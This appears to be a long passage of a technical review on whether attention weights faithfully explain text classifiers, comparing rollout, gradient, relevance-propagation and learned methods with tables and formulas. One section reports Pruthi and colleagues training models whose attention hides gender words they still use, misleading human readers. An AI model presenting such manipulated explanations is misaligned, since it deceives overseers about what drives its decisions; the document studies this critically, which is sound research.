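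The sports posts had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, but the classifier hardly needed attention for them. This weakens some of the earlier evidence against attention. However, a heat map of a sports post looks as authoritative as any other, and readers cannot tell from it that equal weights would have done nearly as well.

For the second test, they trained eight more models that differed from the original only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights stayed much the same for sentence sentiment, but for records without diabetes they already varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives look less remarkable. A sceptic could object that if retraining the same network gives a different heat map, the map may describe just one training run and is a poor guide to what in the record indicates the absence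 of diabetes.

The third test is whether the weights are useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the LSTM's weights for each text and imposed them on the simple network, which then learned only how to use the words. On all four datasets, the network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, by 5.4 points for diabetes but only 0.7 for sentence sentiment. They conclude that the weights contain a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the particular model.

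That is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, but only indirect evidence that they are faithful. A word can be informative for the simple network without being the one the LSTM relied on. The simple network also received the LSTM's weights for the test texts too, and these may have leaked the LSTM's predictions. For example, an LSTM that has processed a whole review and leans towards "negative" might put its weight on "dull" instead of "charming".

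*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) prevented this by giving a student model the teacher's explanations only during training. Attention was still the most effective of the explanation methods it compared. Attention also did well with transformers in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), which fed a teacher's attribution maps into the attention of a smaller translation model. Attention maps were among the three kinds that helped most, ahead of integrated gradients. But the student also received these maps at test time, and the maps depended on the translation it had to produce. The most helpful maps also tended to be the easiest for another transformer to learn to reproduce, and attention maps were the easiest of all. Attention may therefore have done well partly because its format is convenient.

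In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversary that they thought Jain and Wallace should have trained. It is a complete LSTM classifier that learns to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights different. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term is the difference between their predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their weights, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards that difference more.

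For film reviews, one such adversary's weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Its predictions differed from the original model's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score of 0.905 was as good. For sentence sentiment, the weights could also be changed almost freely, but this was harder for diabetes. At a divergence of 0.409, the diabetes adversary still matched the original's F1 score, but at 0.646 its score fell to 0.690, worse than with equal weights.

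Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how much the weights can change without affecting the prediction, since the search on individual texts found more extreme weights, with less change in the predictions, than any trained adversary. They add that the simple network usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights. But they confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and say this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

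The film-review result seems to favour the sceptics more than Wiegreffe and Pinter allow. The simple network scores 0.700 with the adversary's weights and 0.863 with equal weights, yet the adversary itself classifies reviews as well as the original does. Readers could not tell from its accuracy that its heat maps were pointing them to the wrong words.

### Models trained to hide words

Pruthi and colleagues went further and trained classifiers to keep attention off particular words. In one task, a classifier had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, and the researchers had selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. They added a penalty, $-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$, where $m$ is 1 for gender words and 0 for all others. The penalty grows as the gender words receive a larger share of the attention.

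The penalty cut the share of attention that an LSTM gave to gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while its accuracy in classifying the biographies stayed at 96.4%. An LSTM without access to the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was probably still using them. But in another task, which paired each film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, taking almost all attention away from the review lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

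The researchers also applied the method to BERT, penalising the weights that [CLS] gives to the forbidden words. In a human study, the manipulated heat maps led participants to believe that biased classifiers ignored gender. The maps were plausible but unfaithful, the combination that Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about.

Defenders of attention weights can fairly reply that a model trained to deceive is weak evidence about one trained only to classify. Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention weights provide some insight, but they argue that any such insight depends on knowing what the model was trained to do. A hospital that trained its own classifier knows this, but a regulator who receives a heat map from a company may not.

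### Sentence pairs, translation and self-attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, offer a different defence, which gives up single-text classification with recurrent networks altogether. In such a classifier, a word's attention score depends only on its own vector $h_i$ and on parameters that are the same for every text:

$$u_i=\tanh(Wh_i+b),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(u_i^{\top}c)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j^{\top}c)}$$

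Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text is a gate, a component that turns each vector up or down according to its content. In one of their examples, a review calls a film great but regrets that nobody can get it on home video. The largest weights go to "great", "too" and "bad", so they cover evidence for both labels. When the task involves two texts, the score of a word in one text also depends on a summary of the other. In translation, it depends on what the model has produced so far. Vashishth and colleagues expected the weights to matter more in those tasks.

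The table shows how performance changed when they trained and ran recurrent models with equal attention weights, and when they shuffled a trained model's attention weights. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Normal score | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
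|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment | 83.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| World or business news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN news stories | 63.4 | −30.8 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

The contrast is large, but for sentence pairs it follows almost directly from the model's design. The output layer receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence can affect the result only by changing the weights. Equal weights therefore remove the second sentence's influence, which explains why accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment shows that the model depends on its attention weights, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the reason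 for its answer.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. People said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of simple reading-comprehension questions, so the weights were plausible in both tasks. With the weights shuffled, the classifier still labelled 84% of the reviews correctly, but the question-answering model got only 24% of the questions right. The film-review weights were therefore plausible to people even though the classifier mostly didn't need them.

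In machine translation, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that a transformer's attention often rests on uninformative source tokens instead of the word it is translating. The model uses these tokens to regulate how much it draws on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore consider the weights well suited to explaining the model, even though a reader who expects matching words would think the weights are wrong.

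In their experiment most relevant to transformer classifiers, Vashishth and colleagues trained BERT for the tasks and then shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially, even when the input was a single text. Their gate argument doesn't apply to self-attention, because each position computes its own query from the text, so a word's score depends on which position's query it is scored against.

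Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, suggest a less favourable reading. They replaced every attention map in BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa with that head's average map over many texts, so the weights depended on position but not on the words. When they froze the model and trained a new classifier on its vectors, performance fell by only 8% on average over six tasks. For the smaller RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on sentence sentiment and from 0.78 to 0.69 on a sentence-pair task.

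In about 90% of the average maps, tokens mostly attend to themselves or their neighbours. Averaging preserves this pattern but shuffling destroys it, so much of the damage in the shuffling experiment may come from losing information about position. But a heat map is supposed to show which words mattered in a particular text. Hassid and colleagues did not train the whole model for each task, though, and the better models lost more performance when their attention was replaced with averages, so a current classifier may depend more on its attention than these models did.

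### Heat maps as an aid to human readers

One defence of attention made specifically for transformer classifiers uses CLS-A, the average of the attention weights from the [CLS] token in the last layer. Bhan, Achache and colleagues proposed CLS-A in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* and tested it on DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT. Staff of a consulting firm each labelled 100 film texts, either as positive or negative reviews or as one of two genres. Blue shading highlighted words according to CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random numbers. To make the methods comparable, the researchers set negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero.

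| Task | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People labelled texts significantly faster with CLS-A than with random shading, by 0.7 seconds in the sentiment task and 1.4 seconds in the second genre task. In the first genre task they were slowest with CLS-A, but no method differed significantly from random shading. Bhan and colleagues conclude that CLS-A helps about as much as LIME and SHAP and requires much less computation. The paper reports the number of participants inconsistently, as 50, 25 and 25 for the three tasks in one place and 100, 50 and 50 in another.

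The experiment measures plausibility, or usefulness to readers, and cannot separate this from faithfulness. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that DistilBERT had classified correctly, so any method that highlights typical words for the right label should help. A list of typical horror-film words might speed people up even if it were made without using the classifier. They also found that people answered faster when the classifier was more certain, which they take as a sign of better explanations. A simpler explanation is that some texts are easy for both people and classifiers.

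### A counterfactual condition

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, say that a property $A$ of an input $x$ faithfully explains a prediction $f(x)=\pi$ if $x$ has $A$ and $f(x)$ would not have been $\pi$ without it. Attention weights fail this condition when very different weights give the same prediction, though small numerical differences don't count. They consider this failure less harmful in text classification, where several clues may each be enough for the label.

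As a remedy, Naim and Asher modify Brunner and colleagues' effective attention. They add a column of ones to $T$, the matrix of transformed value vectors, and project each row of attention weights onto the space spanned by the columns of the enlarged matrix. The result, "efficient attention", gives the same output as the original weights, and each row still adds up to 1. Any two rows of weights that produce the same output have the same efficient attention.

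They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would let readers treat it as ordinary shares, but a three-token example refutes this. If the tokens' value vectors are the single numbers 1, −1 and 0, and their weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the output is 0.85. The projection gives about 0.76, −0.09 and 0.33, which has the same output and sum but a negative entry. The proof goes wrong when it reduces a longer row to a shorter one, because the remaining entries need not add up to 1. Efficient attention can therefore have negative entries, a drawback of effective attention that it was meant to remove.

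The gap between the head's output and the prediction is more serious. If the efficient attention differs, the output differs too, but later parts of the network can still turn both outputs into the same label probabilities. For example, a two-class output layer computes a single score, so a change in the average that doesn't affect that score doesn't affect the prediction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes a similar limit in a Bayesian analogy, where moving weight between two hypotheses changes a prediction only to the extent that their predictions differ.

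Naim and Asher tested their method on Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent architecture and covered transformers only in theory. Replacing the weights with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, which follows from the mathematics. They then compared the original weights with those of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary and called the difference in efficient attention negligible. But by one of their own measures, the two sets of efficient weights for film reviews differed by 0.33, while the predictions differed by only 0.03. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that different efficient attention means a different prediction.

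In the last test, Naim and Asher replaced the weights $A$ with $1-A$, and the predictions changed much more. They wanted this counterfactual result, but it may have a simpler cause. For a text of 179 words, the entries of $1-A$ add up to 178 instead of 1. Unless they were rescaled, the output layer received a vector far larger than any in training, and a changed prediction would be weak evidence of which words mattered.

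### Conditions for using attention weights

Attention weights can be defended as explanations only under certain conditions, which have to be checked for each classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this view in a later summary, AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), where they caution against a single verdict for all models and tasks. Someone who wants to present attention weights as reasons should first check that the classifier loses accuracy with equal or constant weights, and that retraining leaves the heat maps much the same. They also need to know that nobody trained the model to keep its attention away from certain words.

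A heat map that passes these checks is worth testing, but its faithfulness still has to be measured. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* tests its attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the predictions change. This is a sensible standard for others who defend attention as explanation, and it matters most for transformers, because the CLS-A experiment did not measure faithfulness and Naim and Asher did not test a transformer. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still considers raw attention maps unreliable as causal explanations. Without a faithfulness test, CLS-A can reasonably serve as a reading aid, as long as nobody presents the shaded words as the classifier's reasons.

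## The case for combining attention with values, gradients or learned weights

Many researchers accept that raw attention weights make poor explanations but still think the weights hold useful information. On this view, the weights are incomplete. They have no sign, so a heavily weighted word may count for or against the label. They also aren't specific to any label, and each attention map describes only one layer. These researchers therefore propose combining the weights with other quantities from the network. Serrano and Smith had already found a hint that this works. The product of weight and gradient beat the weight alone in every model they tested, though none of the models was a transformer.

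*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why we should use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist, and these combinations raise the same question. Saliency methods, such as gradient times input, score the input words directly for a chosen label. Raw attention has the advantage that it needs no extra computation and is part of the model's own calculation. A method that adds gradients loses some of this advantage, so it matters how much the attention weights still contribute to the explanation.

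### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to trace the weights back through all the layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each attention weight as the share of information that one position takes from another. They average the heads of layer $l$ into one map $W^{(l)}$ and mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection. Then they multiply the maps from the bottom up:

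$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12W^{(l)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad \tilde A^{(1)}=A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)}$$

In an invented two-layer model, the first layer gives these weights to [CLS], "of" and "dull", in that order.

| Position | First-layer weights | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| of | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 |
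| dull | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |

In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.20 to itself, 0.60 to "of" and 0.20 to "dull". After mixing, these weights become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The rollout score of "dull" is the sum over its three routes to [CLS], $0.60\times0.10+0.30\times0.40+0.10\times0.90=0.27$. For "of" the sum is $0.60\times0.10+0.30\times0.55+0.10\times0.05=0.23$, and the remaining 0.50 goes to [CLS]. A heat map of the last layer would shade "of" three times as dark as "dull", but rollout scores "dull" slightly higher because the vector at "of" already included much of "dull" after the first layer.

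The equal mix of attention and identity matrices is a convention, and the result depends on it. Without the identity matrix, "dull" would get 0.68 and "of" 0.12. In *AttCAT*, Qiang, Pan and colleagues cite a finding that information in BERT takes the residual path about three times as often as the attention path, so giving the identity matrix half the weight may be too little. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is careful to use "information flow" only for what rollout computes, not for what happens to the model's vectors.

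Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with a marker for unknown words and recording the change in the prediction. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these estimates, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's [CLS] weights and 0.69 for the first layer's raw weights. Using the first layer's raw weights would therefore have worked nearly as well as rollout. For DistilBERT on sentence sentiment, they compared the scores only with gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

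Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from [CLS] back to each word. Its correlations were about the same as rollout's in the last layer, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. They warn that, unless one corrects for it, both methods favour the start of the text in models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, a group that now includes LLaMA-3.

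Rollout uses only attention weights, so it still explains by attention, although Abnar and Zuidema call it a post hoc method. Like the raw weights, it therefore doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a class, or which class the token affects. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, for image classifiers, the rollout map is the same whichever class scores highest.

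### Attention times gradient

Gradients can supply both the sign and the label. If $y_c$ is the classifier's score for label $c$, the gradient $\partial y_c/\partial\alpha_{ij}$ is the rate at which that score changes as the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ grows. The combined score is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}$$

In the earlier review, the attention weights were 0.60 for "of", 0.30 for "dull" and 0.10 for "film". Suppose this head feeds the output layer directly, and the gradients of the "negative" score with respect to these weights are 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.06 for "of", 0.60 for "dull" and −0.05 for "film", so "dull" ranks first and "film" counts slightly against the label. The "positive" score has its own gradients, so it gets its own map.

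The gradient also depends on the value vector and the later layers, which raw attention weights ignore. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives the gradient with respect to the input words for a one-layer attention classifier, and describes its sensitivity to the later linear layers as a useful insight that attention misses. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would only partly fix this omission, because a length has no sign.

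The sign of a product can still be misleading, because the gradient is computed as if each weight could change alone, while the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. In the example, the three products add up to a score of 0.61 for "negative". Removing "of" and rescaling the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 raises that score to about 1.38, even though the product for "of" was positive.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how often raw attention gets the direction of an item's effect wrong. They replaced the highest-scoring item in each input and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score implied. The table gives the share of inputs where it moved the other way.

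| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In nearly a third of the reviews, then, the most heavily weighted word counted against the prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the gradient's sign, but their figures suggest that its size matters at least as much. Multiplying attention by the sign keeps the same top word and corrects only its direction. Multiplying by the size did at least as well on all three datasets, even though it gives no direction and so can help only by choosing a better top word. The text models were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and only the image task used transformers. Most methods also got the direction wrong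 more often as the researchers added layers, which suggests they would be less reliable on a twelve-layer classifier.

Liu, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Exploring Attention-based Explanation for Transformer Models in Text Classification*, also attribute the mixed results of earlier work to attention weights' lack of direction. Their methods, AGrad and RePAGrad, turn the attention weights of BERT and other transformer text classifiers into scores for or against a label. These scores were more faithful and more consistent than those of existing methods, but slightly less resilient than raw attention. *Grad-SAM* (2022) multiplies BERT's attention weights by their gradients, which makes its maps specific to a label. It sets negative gradients to zero, so the maps cannot show the words that count against that label.

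AttCAT uses a different gradient. For each token $i$ and layer $l$, Qiang and colleagues take the token's output vector $z_i^l$, multiply it by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that vector, and scale the result by the token's attention weight. They average over the $H$ heads and add up the layers:

$$\text{AttCAT}_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_i^{l,h}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_i^l}\cdot z_i^l\right)$$

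The term in brackets is gradient times input, applied to an inner layer. It supplies the sign and the label, while the attention weight, which is always positive, only scales the term. For "i do not like this movie", which BERT classified as negative, "not" scored 0.72 and "like" −0.37.

Including the attention weights does seem to help. In Qiang and colleagues' deletion test on film reviews, removing the words that AttCAT scored highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.528 on average, compared with 0.406 when the bracketed term alone was used to score them. On a paraphrase task, however, the two methods differed by only 0.005, and raw attention did better than both.

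They added the layers because multiplying them, as rollout does, left almost nothing in their example, where the last layer's scores were close to zero. They attribute those low scores to tokens carrying similar information in deep layers. A simpler reason is probably that a BERT classifier reads only the [CLS] vector from the last layer, so the gradient for every other final vector is zero. The example is also weak evidence against rollout itself, because rollout multiplies attention weights that add up to 1, not scores that can vanish.

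Methods of this kind need a chosen label and a backward pass through the trained network, so they are post-hoc methods that use attention as one component. *Explainable AI* (2026) states that its method relies on integrated gradients for the explanation and uses attention gradients only to indicate how tokens interact.

### Integrating from zero attention

The gradient at the actual weights can be close to zero when a classifier is already certain, even if attention was what made it certain. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, therefore apply integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the input words. The baseline is a layer with all its weights at zero, and the gradient is an average over the path from there to the actual weights:

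$$\text{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\,dt$$

Here $A$ contains the layer's attention maps, $A_h$ is the map of head $h$, $F$ is the model's output, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In practice, a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral, which takes about a second on a graphics processor for BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens. Each attention weight gets its own score, which measures how much that link between two positions contributed to the prediction.

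Their main illustration uses one head of a BERT classifier and one pair of sentences, which the model labelled as contradictory. The weights between [SEP] and other tokens were fairly large but received little attribution. The links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second received the most. The low attribution for [SEP] agrees with Brunner and colleagues' finding that the peak on [SEP] is absent from BERT's effective attention. Still, one head on one example can't establish how often large [SEP] weights are irrelevant.

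Broader evidence comes from removing whole heads. When Hao and colleagues removed the two heads with the highest attribution from every layer, accuracy fell sharply. Removing heads ranked by average attention weight had a much weaker effect. However, they ranked the heads using the correct labels, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

Another test used the links with the highest attribution to build attacks. Inserting only the preposition "with" and the noun "math" into the second sentence of a pair cut accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on pairs where one sentence entails the other. The method had evidently found patterns that the classifier relied on.

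The zero starting point is artificial, because the softmax never produces a row of zeros. Like the other gradient methods, self-attention attribution is post-hoc, but it scores the attention links, so it suits someone who wants to know which parts of an attention map mattered. Scoring each word requires a further step. Hao and colleagues instead join the strongest links into a tree that ends at [CLS].

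### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. If two inputs contribute 4 and 1 to a sum with a relevance of 10, they receive 8 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance that reaches a word is its attribution score.

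Attention complicates the division because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. Its output is $O=AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the value vectors. *AttnLRP* (2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between the two. Leaving out a small term that prevents division by zero, the shares are

$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{O_{jp}},\qquad R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{O_{jp}}$$

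where $j$ is the position receiving information, $i$ the position it comes from, and $p$ one number in the value vector. The half assigned to $A$ then goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP, the method of *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. The weights still decide how much each position receives, but the method doesn't explain how the weights themselves arose.

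*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes an older variant that is closer to heat maps. The method calculates the relevance of every attention weight, multiplies it by the weight's gradient for the chosen label, and keeps only the positive results. It then adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connections and combines the layers.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product can make the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Take $y=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. In a network that calculates $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, so the final scores are 6, 6 and 12. In a network that calculates $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6, even though the function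 is the same. Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 in both networks, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier without a softmax. Two versions that differed only in the order of multiplication gave AttnLRP scores with a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. The multiplications in a standard transformer can't be reordered because the softmax comes between them, so the example shows that the equal split is arbitrary, but not how much error it causes in BERT.

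You and colleagues then compared the methods on BERT-base classifiers for short sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its deletion score, which measures how much better the prediction holds up when the lowest-scored tokens are deleted first than when the highest-scored ones are.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
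|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On short sentences, skipping the softmax step more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. You et al. suggest two reasons. When a head spreads its weight evenly by default, the softmax rule may give relevance to tokens that contributed nothing. The rule also relies on a linear approximation, which can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a whole token.

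On film reviews the improvement was only 0.01. The study attributes most of the benefit to the middle and later layers, which fits the results on short sentences. On the reviews, however, the highest correlation (0.30) came from skipping the softmax only in roughly the first seven to nine layers, and skipping it only in the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20.

Agreement with leave-one-out also differs from success in the deletion test. In that test, AttnLRP stayed ahead of CP-LRP on short sentences, and both beat leave-one-out itself on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to leave-one-out on the reviews, because the researchers scored single tokens but deleted them in blocks of 16. The low figures for rollout also call for some caution, because the formula You and colleagues give for it leaves out the identity matrix.

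Relevance propagation is a post-hoc method that uses attention weights just as it uses every other part of the network. Its rules are still changing. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions for transformers ignored the encoding of word positions and so failed to preserve the total relevance.

### Choosing a reduction for each prediction

Mylonas and colleagues kept the attention weights and looked for a better way to read them. Their method, Optimus, generates every reduction in their catalogue and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness measure for the text in question. To calculate the measure, they replace each of the $S$ tokens in turn with a marker for unknown words and compute

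$$\text{RFT}=\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

$v_i$ is the fall in the label's probability when the marker replaces a token with a positive score, or the rise when it replaces a token with a negative score. The rank $r_i$ is 1 for the token with the largest score, so mistakes near the top of the ranking count the most.

The Optimus evaluation on BERT compared ten methods and variants over seven datasets, three of which were scored for both tokens and sentences. Optimus had an average rank of 2.4, compared with 7.7 for the usual average over heads and layers and 6.7 for integrated gradients. But this ranking used RFT, the measure that Optimus maximises. Against human rationales, Optimus ranked 3.6, while Optimus Batch, a version that needs less computation, ranked 2.4. Optimus Batch uses an initial set of texts to choose one reduction, then applies it to all later texts.

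A deeper problem with the search for each text is that Optimus looks for the attention map closest to an explanation it has already computed. Replacing every token in turn and recording the change produces leave-one-out scores, which would get the highest possible RFT because they put the largest changes first and give each the correct sign. The search took 132 seconds per film review, compared with 3.5 seconds for integrated gradients.

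Optimus Batch avoids most of this computing time. After the initial search, it takes only about 0.01 seconds per film review and still displays attention weights directly. The full version also displays attention weights, but it uses a post-hoc test to choose which ones.

### Learning the combination from human rationales

*Learning to Explain* replaces the fixed rules with ExpNet, a small neural network, and keeps BERT frozen. For each token, ExpNet receives the 24 last-layer attention weights between the token and [CLS], 12 in each direction. It combines them through a hidden layer of 16 units into a score between 0 and 1, and a token counts as important if its score is above 0.5. ExpNet is trained only on rationales for texts that BERT classified correctly.

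The test covers sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). ExpNet trains on rationales from two of these tasks and marks words in the third. People wrote the training rationales for hate speech, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote those for the other two tasks. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the test rationales, which all came from human annotators.

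| Task left out of training | ExpNet | Best rival method | Last-layer attention | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.327 | 0.258 |
| Grammar | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.353 | 0.387 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.362 | 0.293 |

ExpNet came first in all three tasks, ahead of twelve other methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and AttCAT. It processed about 14 texts per second, compared with 19 for raw attention and about one for SHAP.

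The comparison favours ExpNet, however, because it could vary how many words it marked, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number (15 tokens in the grammar task). Fifteen tokens covered most of a typical sentence, so those methods found 88% to 100% of the right words but also marked many wrong ones, and random choice beat them all. On sentiment, ExpNet marked more than twice as many words as the annotators did, and 28.5% of its choices were right, compared with 39.1% for the best other method. On a measure that ignores the cutoff, ExpNet came first only on sentiment.

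A more basic objection is that training on human rationales rewards plausibility. ExpNet learns which words people would mark, and nothing in its training penalises it for marking a word that BERT did not use. If a classifier relied on gender words that no annotator would accept as a reason, training would push ExpNet to leave them out. Training only on correct predictions adds to the risk, since people often want explanations for predictions they suspect are wrong.

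*Learning to Explain* argues that deletion tests are unreliable and that agreement with people is a sounder standard when the stakes are high. It reports no test of faithfulness and concedes that the outputs reflect how annotators reason.

One of its own experiments strengthens the objection. On hate speech, a version that used only the weights from each token to [CLS] matched human judgement best, scoring 0.503 and beating the full network. Those weights cannot affect the prediction, because the classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector.

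ExpNet is therefore a post-hoc method, even though attention weights are its only input. It may help find the words a person would cite for a label. Someone who wants to know what the classifier used would need to test ExpNet's scores by other means.

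## The case for training attention to be explanatory

ExpNet and the gradient methods are meant to explain a trained classifier better without changing it. Other researchers prefer to change the classifier by giving its training a second goal, usually as an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it would be something of a coincidence if the attention weights were also good explanations.

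The extra loss term may change the words the classifier relies on along with the attention weights, or it may change only the weights. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, trained an LSTM to put little attention on gender words that it was probably still using. The heat maps can look equally convincing in both cases.

### Tying each vector to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, blame the weak link between a word and its vector. An LSTM classifier only has to produce one label, so its encoder can discard what identifies each word and copy the evidence for the label to every position. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the classifier's score before the final squashing function is a weighted average of scores for single positions:

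$$W\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)+b=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(Wh_t+b)$$

The bracket on the right is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on position $t$. In an example from an ordinary LSTM, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction. This probably explains why Jain and Wallace could change the weights so much with little effect on the prediction.

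Tutek and Šnajder's main remedy penalises the distance between each vector $h_t$ and the input vector $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert_2^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their other remedy masks 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict both the masked words and the label. The table gives F1 scores for single-layer LSTMs with additive attention. The brackets show how each score changes after the trained weights are shuffled.

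| Task | Ordinary training | With tying | With masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| World or business news | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
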